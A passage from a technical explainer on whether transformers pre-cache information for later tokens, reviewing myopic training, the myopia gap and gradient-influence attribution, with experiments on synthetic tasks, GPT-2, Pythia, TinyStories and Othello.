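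Other work has varied the source. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states influences text that looks ordinary. A regression fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. A control model gave a poor fit, although its states still identified the current hidden state more often than chance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to data with several underlying generators. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which tests two sources that react to each other, a linear probe recovered the beliefs about each source with an R² of at least 0.992. However, the probe read the state after the last layer, which later positions cannot use.

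### Whether the objective is still local

According to the forum post, a transformer tracks differences in the entire future even though its explicit training is only on next-token prediction. One reader objected to this description of training. He found it more useful to treat the whole document as one small batch of training examples, with training reducing the prediction error over all of it. Someone replied that the post's wording was right because this was still "local next-token accuracy", averaged over the positions of the text, and different from an objective that explicitly includes several future tokens. The reader, writing as a programmer, answered that he saw no practical difference between two functions that always return the same value.

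The chain rule supports the reader as far as the value of the loss is concerned. An objective that scored the probability of the whole document would be the same function of the weights, with the same gradients. Even scoring the next two tokens together adds nothing new if the model may read the first before it predicts the second:

−log p(tokens i+1 and i+2 | tokens 1 to i) = ℓ_i + ℓ_(i+1)

Summed over a text, this counts nearly every loss twice and leaves the best possible model unchanged.

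The reply is right about an objective that requires position i to predict token i+2 without seeing token i+1. For the sequences "A x A" and "B x B", that objective would require the output at position 1 to distinguish A from B, which next-token training does not. Shai and colleagues expect optimal multi-token prediction to require the same belief states as next-token prediction but to distribute them differently across the layers. Neither the reader's description nor the reply's determines where in the network the information has to be.

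### Reading the original tokens again

A transformer doesn't have to keep that information in the state at the latest position. The proof for recurrent networks relies on everything from the past passing through one vector, but attention gives a transformer direct access to the states at every earlier position. In the A/B example, the first state at position 1 is the embedding of the letter, so position 2 can attend to it, copy the letter and predict the third token. This requires no further computation at position 1, as long as training leaves the embeddings of A and B distinguishable. They differ from the start because developers normally initialise them with random numbers.

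Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, state this objection outright. Because attention can look up past tokens when it needs them, they argue, next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress the past into a compact summary at every step. Their definition of a belief state does not mention hidden states of a source. A vector b_t is a belief state if, for any bounded quantity f that depends on the future tokens,

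average of f given b_t = average of f given tokens 1 to t

Perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this, as the A/B example shows. Since x follows both A and B, the last layer could produce exactly the same vector after either one, and the model could still make every prediction correctly. That vector would not be a belief state, because it doesn't determine the third token. Teoh and colleagues and *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) therefore add training objectives meant to produce belief states.

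For a transformer, the theoretical argument constrains the earlier states only as a group. If two histories imply different futures, at least one of the states that later positions can read must differ between the two histories. Storing the raw tokens is enough to meet this condition.

There is evidence that trained transformers solve such tasks by re-reading earlier tokens. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examined a small transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model. The transformer's attention layer collected recent tokens into a form that a linear probe could decode, and the transformer's predictions almost exactly matched those of the theoretical predictor that uses a fixed window of recent tokens.

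How much accuracy such a window loses depends on the source. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) derives an error that shrinks with the window length M as α^⌊M/N⌋, where N is the order of the source and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number α is smaller when the influence of past tokens fades faster. With α = 0.5 and N = 1, a window of ten tokens reduces this factor to about 0.001. Near-optimal prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network carries a summary forward. The largest model that Balcells and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted typical sources about as well as a rule based on the last three to five tokens, although its inner states contained enough information to do better on most of those sources.

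Finding a belief state with a probe doesn't show how the network produced it. The network may have calculated it afresh from the earlier tokens, or updated one stored at an earlier position. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their networks perform such updates. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compares states recovered from transformers with the true states of a source. It likewise treats as unsupported the stronger claim that the whole computation moves from one such state to the next.

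That claim cannot be literally true over long stretches of text, because passing a belief from one position to the next uses up a layer. The four-layer networks of Shai and colleagues could therefore pass a belief along at most four times, too few for a window of ten tokens. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) pointed out that transformers are excellent at recalling past inputs but can apply only a fixed number of transformations to an internal state, so they cannot keep updating it indefinitely. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, instead treat attention as building up the belief state from information at earlier positions. They adapted the equations of optimal prediction to what attention can do, and could then predict the attention pattern and the vectors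 it moves.

### When a later position cannot do the work itself

Re-reading is not enough when the later position has too few layers or too little width to turn the raw tokens into the information needed for the prediction. In the story about Marta, suppose a twelve-layer network computes only in layer 8, after the nurse's shout, that the next word should name a doctor. If the state at "Marta" already records her profession, attention in layer 9 can find that record and copy her name. If the earlier states hold only raw words, the network must find every character, determine each one's profession and choose between them in the remaining four layers.

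The later position could start in an earlier layer and work out all the professions before identifying which one matters. But then a single hidden state would have to hold the intermediate results for every character, along with any other information about the story that might be needed. The earlier positions can do this work in parallel, each with its own hidden state and its own pass through the layers. This saves depth only when the later position needs many layers of computation to identify what to look for. If that is available from the start, the later position can fetch the raw words in layer 1 and process them in the layers that follow.

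A network that is short of layers or width would predict some later tokens less well without the stored record. Even so, the record may come from direct learning or circuit sharing rather than from the loss at the later position. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task around such a shortage, which let them test whether a network still learns the early computation when no gradient from later losses can reach it.

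## What happens when later-token gradients are removed

In myopic training, later positions can still attend to every earlier state, but their errors aren't used to adjust how the network computes those states. The difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one estimates how much the later-token gradients contribute.

### Reading the past without training it

The method changes only attention, because attention is the only route between positions. In each attention layer, the program of Wu and colleagues does three things:

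1. It computes the query, key and value at every position from the current states, as usual.
2. It makes a detached copy of every state, which the backward pass treats as a constant. It multiplies the copies by the same matrices W_K and W_V to get a second set of keys and values.
3. At each position, it uses the ordinary key and value for that position and the copied keys and values for all earlier ones.

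If ṽ_i is the value computed from the copy at position i, the attention output at position j is

o_j = a_jj v_j + sum of a_ji ṽ_i over all i < j

Like any stop-gradient, this one changes only the backward pass. In the story about Marta, a prediction error after the nurse's shout can still adjust the matrices that select and transform information from Marta's first mention. But the gradient goes no further, so it cannot change what the lower layers record at that mention.

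The resulting update adjusts the weights to improve each position's prediction of its own next token, treating the states at earlier positions as fixed. It is not the gradient of the total loss, and in general it is not the gradient of any function. Because all positions share the same weights, each step also changes those earlier states. A step can therefore raise the total loss if it erases information that later positions were using.

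Wu and colleagues define the point at which such training should settle. Weights θ̃ are myopic if the choice θ = θ̃ minimises

sum of ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all positions i

where θ̃ produces the earlier states and θ does the work at position i. In other words, given the past that these weights produce, no other weights would do better at the current position. Simply minimising ℓ_i with one shared set of weights would not capture this, because changing the shared weights would also change the earlier states and so reward preparation.

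They prove that myopic training reaches such a point under certain conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), and it must depend more on how the weights are used at the current position than on how they are used at earlier ones. Transformer losses are not convex, so the proof explains what the method aims for but does not guarantee that a real training run achieves it.

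### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

The myopia gap is the price of ignoring later positions:

myopia gap = (lowest total loss of any myopic weights) − (lowest total loss of any weights)

The gap cannot be negative, because the second term is the lowest loss over a set of weights that includes the myopic ones. An experiment compares one finished training run of each kind, and neither is likely to have reached its lowest possible loss, so the measured difference is only an estimate of the gap.

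A small gap means that a model could do about as well without pre-caching, but it doesn't show that a particular normal model does no pre-caching. Wu and colleagues explain this by splitting the gap into two parts. Ignoring the future lets each position predict its own next token better, and they call this gain the myopia bonus. It also leaves later positions without prepared information, and they call this loss the myopia malus. The gap is the malus minus the size of the bonus, so it can be small even when both are large.

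Suppose the state at the first "Marta" can record either that she is tired, which lowers the loss on "yawned" by 1.0, or that she is a doctor, which lowers later losses by 1.1 in total, but not both. Normal training stores her profession, and myopic training stores her tiredness. The normal model's total loss is only 0.1 lower, even though it uses all the available space for pre-caching.

To detect this kind of sacrifice, Wu and colleagues define a second quantity for a particular model with weights θ*, the local myopia bonus:

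local bonus = largest value, over all θ, of the sum of [ℓ_i(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓ_i(θ*, …, θ*, θ)] over all positions i

The bonus is estimated by freezing a normal model and training a second one from scratch, which takes its keys and values for earlier positions from the frozen model. The earlier states stay as the normal model computed them, and only the computation at the current position can change. No later position uses the second model's states, so the second model can use all its capacity to predict the next token.

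With the invented numbers for Marta, and assuming that no other route produces either record, the two measures behave as follows:

| Situation at "Marta" | Normal model stores | Myopic model stores | Myopia gap | Local bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room for one record | profession | tiredness | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| room for both | both | tiredness | 1.1 | 0 |
| one record serves both purposes | that record | that record | 0 | 0 |

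The local bonus detects pre-caching only when pre-caching worsens the prediction at the current position. In the second row, the model has spare room, so pre-caching does not worsen that prediction and only the gap reveals it. The third row is the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Even there, the two zeros do not prove that later losses did not help build the record, since a normal model may also pre-cache something that later positions could easily have computed themselves.

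Wu and colleagues define the breadcrumbs hypothesis by a small gap. However, circuit sharing continues under myopic training, so a small gap does not show whether the features came from breadcrumbs or from sharing.

### Tasks that require preparation

For the first test, Wu and colleagues designed a task in which preparing early is clearly the better strategy. Each position n receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The model must output

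y_n = x_n if the switch is 0

y_n = sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10)) if the switch is 1

The sine of the current number helps only with answers at the next ten positions, and only if at least one of their switches is 1. Because it never helps with the current answer, direct learning doesn't train the model to compute it at any position, so there is no sine computation for circuit sharing to spread to other positions.

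In the efficient solution for these two-layer networks, each position computes one sine in the first layer, and a later position adds up ten of them in the second. If the earlier positions don't compute their sines in advance, the later position must collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in its last feed-forward network.

Wu and colleagues trained each model on 30 million sequences of 64 positions. They measured the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They divided it by p because only that fraction of positions requires the sum. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

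| p | Myopic training | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The normal models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than outputting zero. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that a given sine won't be used at any of the next ten positions. The normal models still learned to compute it, so later losses can train a model to compute a feature that is rarely useful.

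Linear probes confirmed that the normal models used the efficient solution. The state after the first layer contained the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier ones, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is less than 10⁻²⁰. In the myopic model, the correlations suggested that the model computed a crude approximation of the sum at the later position.

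Rofin and colleagues found a similar contrast between two tasks that use ordinary tokens. Each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the model must then output the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, it must output the token that most often followed "A". Two-layer myopic models solved Majority perfectly, because a single attention layer can count the raw tokens. On Conditioned Majority, their accuracy on the first output token was 0.76, compared with 0.99 for normal models. This task, like the induction head, requires each position to record the token before it so that a higher layer can find the tokens that followed "A".

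The same researchers trained six-layer transformers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Myopic training was much less stable than normal training and ended with worse performance, but they ran this experiment with only one random seed.

Multiplication is a less artificial test because the network has to learn its own way of dividing the work. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 10 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length. For example, 12 × 34 = 408 becomes 2100 × 4300 = 80400000, with each digit as a separate token. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The myopic model was less accurate than the normal one.

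The padding zeros add no information about the product, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Wu and colleagues suspected that a normally trained model would use these positions for intermediate steps and that a myopic one would not, because predicting the next zero does not require computing any of the product. To test this, they trained both kinds of model on numbers of up to five digits, first padded to five digits and then to ten. The extra zeros improved the normal model and made the myopic one substantially worse.

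This fits their prediction, but the padding gave the myopic model more positions that it wasn't trained to use for preparatory work, and a longer input in which to find the relevant digits. Wu and colleagues think the longer input explains why its accuracy fell instead of staying level. Circuit sharing could have moved some of the calculation into the padding, since the same weights compute the digits of the answer after the equals sign, but any such help was too small to offset the effect of the longer input.

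### Small gaps in GPT-2 and larger ones in Pythia

None of these tasks shows how much preparation ordinary text requires. To measure this, Wu and colleagues trained four models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, cutting each sequence to 64 tokens. Three were the normal model, the myopic model and the model used to measure the local bonus. The fourth was a baseline whose keys and values for earlier positions were all zero, so it had to predict each next token from the current one alone.

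| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| normal | 3.28 |
| myopic | 3.40 |
| locally myopic, reading the normal model's past | 3.26 |
| no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, which means that the myopic model gives the true token a probability about 11% lower on average (geometric mean) than the normal model does. In this experiment, access to earlier positions lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model, in which later losses cannot train earlier states, still gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%.

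The local bonus is only 0.02. A model trained without later-token gradients predicts the next token hardly any better than the normal model, so preparing for later positions seems to harm the normal model's next-token prediction very little. This rules out a large trade-off like the one in the first row of the Marta table, unless the second model's weights were far from the best possible. The results look more like a weak version of the second row, in which preparation brings a modest benefit and barely harms next-token prediction. Wu and colleagues report one loss for each model, without a spread across random seeds, which matters most for a difference as small as 0.02.

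The gap between the normal and myopic models varies with position, which an average over positions hides. Both models were tested on a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books, using a window that moved along the text so that every token appeared at many different positions. The average losses were 4.67 for the normal model and 4.77 for the myopic model, both higher than before because the models had not trained on books. The myopic model had the lower loss at the start of the window, but it soon fell behind as the number of earlier tokens increased.

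Near the start of a sequence, either model has almost no earlier tokens to read, so the lack of prepared information does no harm, and the myopic model can use its whole state to predict the next token. The normal model does slightly worse there, which is direct evidence that preparing for later tokens makes next-token prediction worse. Further on, the benefit of this preparation outweighs the loss.

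To test whether the gap depends on model size, Wu and colleagues used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one further, either normally or myopically, on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They plot the losses but don't list the values. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

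Wu and colleagues started these models from the published Pythia weights, which came from normal training, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. This could bias the gap in either direction. Features that later losses built during the original training may survive, which would make the measured gap too small. But a model that already relies on pre-cached features may need a long time to find other solutions once its training stops maintaining them. The measured gap would then include a temporary penalty from switching methods, which might well be greater for larger models.

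The training settings also changed with model size. Models with up to 160 million parameters processed 512 sequences per update, so they had about 19,500 updates, while the largest processed 64 per update and had about 156,000, with a lower learning rate. Normal and myopic training used the same settings at each size, so they can be compared fairly within a size. But the trend across sizes may partly reflect how far myopic training had moved the weights from their starting point.

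Wu and colleagues suggest that if the gap is small in practice, myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute would serve the immediate prediction. Circuit sharing weakens this argument, since it can give a myopic model features with no immediate use. Wu and colleagues also propose switching to a locally myopic model for especially important tokens or near the end of a text, where there is less to prepare for. GPT-2 would gain little from this on average, since its bonus is 0.02.

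### A much larger gap in a much smaller model

Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and got a very different result. Across ten random seeds, the myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 ± 0.02 and the normal ones 2.53 ± 0.10. With a gap of 0.76, more than six times that of GPT-2, the myopic model gives the true token less than half the probability that the normal model does, on the same kind of average. The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

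| | Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 | Rofin and colleagues, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Entries in each state | 768 | 128 |
| Training sequences | 4.6 million, once each | 256,000, about four times each |
| Updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequence length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Rofin and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is necessary for generating coherent text. Their evidence is the difference in loss, and they did not compare the quality of stories written by the two kinds of model. The comparison shows that removing later-token gradients can raise loss on natural-looking text, as well as on tasks built to require preparation.

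The Pythia trend suggests that larger models pre-cache more, so a network whose layers contain less than 1% as many weights as GPT-2's should have a smaller gap, not a larger one. Model size might still explain the result, because that trend starts at 70 million parameters and a much smaller network may behave differently. With four layers and 128 entries per state, a later position has little capacity to redo work that earlier positions left undone. In the sine task, a similar lack of capacity produced a very large gap in a two-layer network.

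The length of training may matter more. A gap after 1,000 updates could mean that myopic training leads to a worse model, or only that it is slower, as in the one-weight example, where blocking pre-caching delayed the feature without preventing it. The loss curves separate very early and stay apart, so the gap does not depend on exactly when training stopped, but it is unknown whether it would shrink over ten or a hundred times as many updates. The normal models also varied more between seeds than the myopic ones, as one would expect if some runs had formed a useful circuit earlier than others, but Rofin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

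The text may also explain the difference. Children's stories repeat the same few characters and objects, and an induction head, which may depend on pre-caching, makes it easier to copy a name from earlier in the story. MS MARCO passages may give a model fewer chances to copy within 64 tokens. The TinyStories experiment has no model without access to earlier tokens, so we can't tell what share of the benefit of context the myopic model kept. The losses aren't directly comparable either, because the texts differ in difficulty and the models may tokenize them differently.

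The two groups also seem to have cut the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues detach the earlier states first and then multiply them by W_K and W_V. Rofin and colleagues write that it is enough to stop the gradients after computing the keys and values, except those of the current token. Both cuts protect the earlier states from later losses, but they have different effects on the two matrices. For the value matrix, the gradient from the loss at position j through one attention head is

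cut before the matrices: sum of a_ji δ_j h_iᵀ over all i ≤ j

cut after the matrices: a_jj δ_j h_jᵀ

Under the first cut, the model learns to extract useful information from states it cannot change. Under the second, the value matrix learns only from each position's attention to itself. If position 64 divides its attention evenly among all 64 positions, 63 of the 64 terms in its contribution to the value matrix's gradient disappear. The key matrix also loses its terms for earlier positions. The query matrix still learns, but no training has made the earlier positions' keys easier to find.

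The later cut could therefore produce a larger gap because it impairs reading as well as preparation. It does not always prevent reading, since some myopic models solved Majority. But almost any value matrix that keeps the three tokens distinct is good enough for counting, and reading a story probably requires more selective attention. Impaired reading is only a possible cause of the larger gap, because one sentence in a paper may not describe the code exactly, and neither group compared the two cuts on the same model and data.

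There is also no single correct place to cut the gradient. The earlier cut better isolates whether later losses shape the hidden state, because the key and value projections can still learn to read that state. But if keys and values count as part of what the earlier position computes, they also prepare for later use, and the later cut is the consistent choice.

### Longer texts and larger models

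All the language experiments with myopic training used sequences of 64 tokens. Ten sentences of a story are normally longer than that, so none of these models could have connected Marta's introduction with the nurse's shout. In a longer text, more positions can attend to each state, and more losses can train it. The myopic model falls behind as the past grows in the early part of the GPT-2 curve, which suggests that the gap might be larger in long texts, but 64-token sequences are too short to show whether it keeps widening.

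No one appears to have replicated myopic training on longer texts or on models larger than 2.8 billion parameters as of October 2026. Two experiments from that year bear indirectly on the question. One of them, *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), cuts gradients between groups of layers instead of between positions. Each group trains on its own prediction loss, and the groups above it take its output as input but cannot change it.

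With four groups, the simplest version of this method raised the loss by 0.132 in a model of 125 million parameters, close to the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found when they cut gradients between positions. The lowest group alone nearly matched the loss of the whole network, and the groups above it improved little on what they received. The paper calls this representation myopia. As in myopic training, the lower computation was not trained to produce anything useful only to later computation. At 400 million parameters, though, the increase in loss fell to 0.112, and it also fell for two other versions of the method. The increase in loss from cutting gradients therefore does not have to grow with model size, although two sizes are little evidence of a trend.

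In the other experiment, Monea and colleagues trained models of 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, with contexts of 4,096 tokens. They kept the later-token gradients but gave storage and prediction separate slots. If storage and prediction compete for the same state, as in the first row of the Marta table, separating them should lower the loss.

It did, by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. However, the second slot also gives the network an extra round of computation before each prediction, so Monea and colleagues trained a control that has the extra round but uses the same slot for both jobs. Separation still helped relative to this control, by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. The main results come from one run per model, but a check with three seeds at 131 million parameters found the same advantage.

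The benefit of separation alone thus stayed almost constant over a thirtyfold increase in size, and the total improvement grew because of the extra computation. That benefit, about 0.02, happens to match the local bonus in GPT-2, but the two experiments measure different things. The local bonus comes from improving only the predictions while the stored past stays fixed, whereas separate slots can improve the stored information too.

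The growing myopia gap in Pythia is compatible with a roughly constant loss of next-token accuracy from using the same states to predict the next token and prepare for later ones. Larger models have more room in each state, so they may prepare more for later tokens without giving up more next-token accuracy. The gap would then widen while the competition between the two jobs stayed small, as in the second row of the Marta table. Testing this would require measuring both the myopia gap and the local bonus in models of several sizes, all trained from scratch.

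## Which part of the training signal built a given feature

The myopia gap measures how much worse a model predicts without gradients from later tokens, but it doesn't identify which features those gradients would have built. Blocking them also changes the course of training, so a myopic model may learn solutions that would be unnecessary in a normal one. Rofin and colleagues therefore developed a method that leaves training unchanged and measures how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each contribute to a particular feature.

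### Measuring the contribution of each part

The method requires two identical training runs:

1. Train a model normally and save its final weights, θ*.
2. Fit a linear probe for the feature at a chosen layer and position. The probe's weights form a direction w in the hidden state.
3. Train the model again with the same starting weights, random seed and order of texts, so that it goes through the same changes and ends at θ* again.
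4. At every step of this second run, split the gradient into its three parts and calculate how far each part moves the feature towards its final value.

The second run is necessary because the direction w and the final weights are unknown until the first run has finished. Saving every gradient from the first run would avoid a second run but would require an enormous amount of disk space.

Let h_i(θ) be the hidden state that the weights θ produce at position i after the chosen layer. The feature mismatch compares the feature's value under the current weights with its value under the final ones:

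R(θ) = ½ [w · h_i(θ) − w · h_i(θ*)]²

The influence of a gradient part G is the rate at which this mismatch changes as the weights move along G:

influence of G = d/dε R(θ + εG) at ε = 0, which equals ∇R(θ) · G

Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along −G, so a positive influence means that the training step brings the feature closer to its final value. If the step size η is small, these reductions add up to the whole initial mismatch:

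R(starting weights) ≈ η × sum over all steps of (direct + pre-cached + shared influence)

In the earlier example with a single weight, h1 starts at 0.5 and ends at 1. The initial mismatch is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125, and its gradient is −0.5. Multiplying this gradient by the direct, pre-cached and shared gradients (0, −1 and −1) gives influences of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the mismatch will fall by 0.1, but it falls by 0.08 because the formula leaves out the curvature of R. Over a full training run with very small steps, pre-caching and sharing would each account for half of the reduction.

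With pre-caching blocked, h1 still reached 1, only more slowly, so attributing half of h1's movement to pre-caching does not mean that h1 would have moved only half as far without it. Influence divides up the changes in one training run, whereas myopic training shows what happens in a different run, so the two methods can give different estimates of how much pre-caching matters.

The calculation needs an adjustment for Adam, the optimiser that Rofin and colleagues used. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Because the square of a sum differs from the sum of the squares, running Adam separately on each part of the gradient would give three steps that do not add up to the real one. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate m for each part but use the same v, calculated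 from the whole gradient, for all three:

m_t(part) = β m_(t−1)(part) + (1 − β) G_t(part)

step(part) = −η / (√v̂_t + c) × m_t(part) / (1 − β^t)

Here β controls how slowly old gradients fade from the average, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and v̂ is v after a correction for starting at zero. The three steps now add up exactly to the step that Adam takes. However, a large gradient from one part increases v, which shrinks the steps attributed to the other parts. The formula already includes the minus sign of the step, so applying the formula literally would reverse the sign of the influence. In the published results, positive values still mean movement towards the final feature.

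The mismatch is measured against the feature's final value, whether or not that value is correct. Because the mismatch starts above zero and ends at zero, the three influences should have a positive total for almost any direction, even one that tracks nothing in the text. Whether the network learned a feature therefore has to be judged from the probe's accuracy, not from the total. The useful information is how the total divides among the three influences.

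### Two tasks with known solutions

Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on Majority and Conditioned Majority, the tasks that begin with ten random tokens. They tracked the feature "the most frequent token so far" in Majority and "the preceding token is A" in Conditioned Majority. Neither feature helps predict the random tokens.

They trained four kinds of two-layer model, each with ten random seeds. Training was either normal or myopic, and the model used either one set of weights throughout or separate sets for the first ten positions and the rest. The table gives the accuracy on the first answer:

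| Training | Weights | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | one set | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| normal | separate sets | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| myopic | one set | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| myopic | separate sets | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Probes on the state after the first layer recovered both features least reliably from the myopic models with separate weights. Restoring either pre-caching or weight sharing made the probes more accurate.

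From position 10 onwards in Majority, the model has to predict the most frequent token, so direct learning trains the weights to compute it. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, it then runs the same computation at earlier positions too. The influence measurements agree with this account. The feature was mostly shared during the random tokens, and this changed at the tenth token, where the feature first helps predict the next one.

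In Conditioned Majority, recording whether the preceding token was "A" does not improve the next prediction at any position. The random tokens can't be predicted, and the correct answers depend on the first ten tokens, regardless of which token came immediately before. Direct learning therefore never trains the first layer to record this information, so there is no learned feature for sharing to spread to other positions. Only gradients from the losses on the answers, passing back through the second attention layer, can train the first layer to record it.

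The myopic models' accuracy of 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess would be right nearly half the time. Ties are common in such short sequences, and any of the tied tokens counts as correct.

The influence measurements were less clear for Conditioned Majority. Pre-caching produced the record in the normal model with separate weights, as expected, but the measurements showed no clear pattern in the ordinary model with one set of weights. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the answers led this model to learn a less reliable shortcut, which would also explain its slightly lower accuracy. The attribution method may therefore not single out pre-caching in a standard transformer, even when blocking pre-caching makes a task unlearnable.

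### Squares that do not affect the next move

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. Rofin and colleagues trained their transformer on 5.12 million games of random legal moves. The input listed only the squares played, so the transformer had to infer the colours of the discs. Because the moves were random, it only needed to know which moves were legal to make the best possible prediction.

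They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal next moves. The other occupied squares are irrelevant to the next prediction but may matter a few moves later. Probes recovered useful squares more accurately than irrelevant ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The 95% intervals for the influence of each part were:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Irrelevant squares |
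|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| all three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model still learns something about them because the pre-cached and shared parts are positive. Sharing contributes more than pre-caching (the midpoints of their intervals are 6.4 and 1.8), although the intervals just overlap. A disc that is irrelevant after one move may determine the legal moves at another point or in another game, and the same weights compute its colour each time.

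However, the shared part also includes pre-caching at other positions. For example, losses late in the game might train the network to record a disc's colour at move 30, and the same weights might then record it at move 20 as well. For the state at move 20, this counts as sharing, so the pre-cached figure may understate how much later losses contributed overall. Probes recovered the board much less accurately in the myopic Othello model than in the normal one, which suggests a larger role for pre-caching than the influence figures do. But the myopic model's unstable training could also have damaged its representation of the board.

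All these figures come from one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between random seeds. To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth position from the 4th to the 56th. They call the results for individual squares quite noisy. Direct influence seemed to become less important relative to pre-caching later in the game, but they want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

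The test of usefulness can also miss relevant discs because it changes only one disc at a time. If two separate lines of discs each make the same move legal, changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal because of the other line. The test can then classify discs in both lines as irrelevant, even though a network that ignored both lines would make a mistake.

### Why the board model looks fragile

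The Othello result may explain an earlier puzzle about what such models learn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models that predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them on small sets of boards, each randomly labelled 0 or 1. They then checked how the models labelled other boards. A model that relies on the whole board should not systematically give two different boards the same label.

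Their transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for perfect separation. It scored only 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network they tested showed the same pattern. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true boards.

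Rofin and colleagues attribute this preference for what determines the next move to the direct part of the gradient, which trains only the useful squares. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they did not run the labelling test on their own model, so the link between a square's influence and a model's behaviour on new tasks is still an inference.

A model can also contain information that it does not readily use, even after a little fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer to tell which colour had more discs, which depends on every occupied square. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. Predicting moves had therefore given the network information about the whole board, or at least a good basis for working it out.

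The fragility also depends on the training games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared two existing Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. The championship model usually failed to recognise that different openings had led to the same board. When the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it immediately began to fail. The model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests.

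A lack of direct learning does not explain why the championship model represented the board worse than the random-game model. Predicting an expert's move requires some knowledge of strategy, so more squares should be useful in championship games than in random ones. The championship model should therefore have represented the board better if direct learning were the main factor. The variety of the training games probably matters as well. Since Rofin and colleagues used random games, their explanation applies most clearly to differences between squares within one model.

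### Syntax and story position

To study ordinary language, Rofin and colleagues returned to their four-layer models trained on children's stories. They examined 21 features. Ten were common parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and ten were common grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb. The last was a token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The training texts were 64-token excerpts that began at random points, so the network had to infer this position from the content rather than from the token's place in the excerpt.

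For the grammatical features, direct influence was clearly larger than pre-cached influence at all four layers. Probes also recovered these features about as well from myopic models as from normal ones. Knowing that a word is an adjective helps predict the next word, which may be a noun, so a model can learn to recognise adjectives without any signal from later positions. The comparison leaves out circuit sharing, which may also contribute a great deal because the same grammatical distinctions are useful throughout a text.

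For story position, by contrast, pre-cached influence was larger than direct influence in layers 2 and 3 and smaller in layer 1. Pre-cached influence must be zero in layer 4, the last layer. During training, pre-caching began to affect the feature only after a delay, possibly when a circuit that uses the feature formed. A record of how far the story has progressed stays nearly correct for many tokens, so later positions could reuse it instead of recomputing it.

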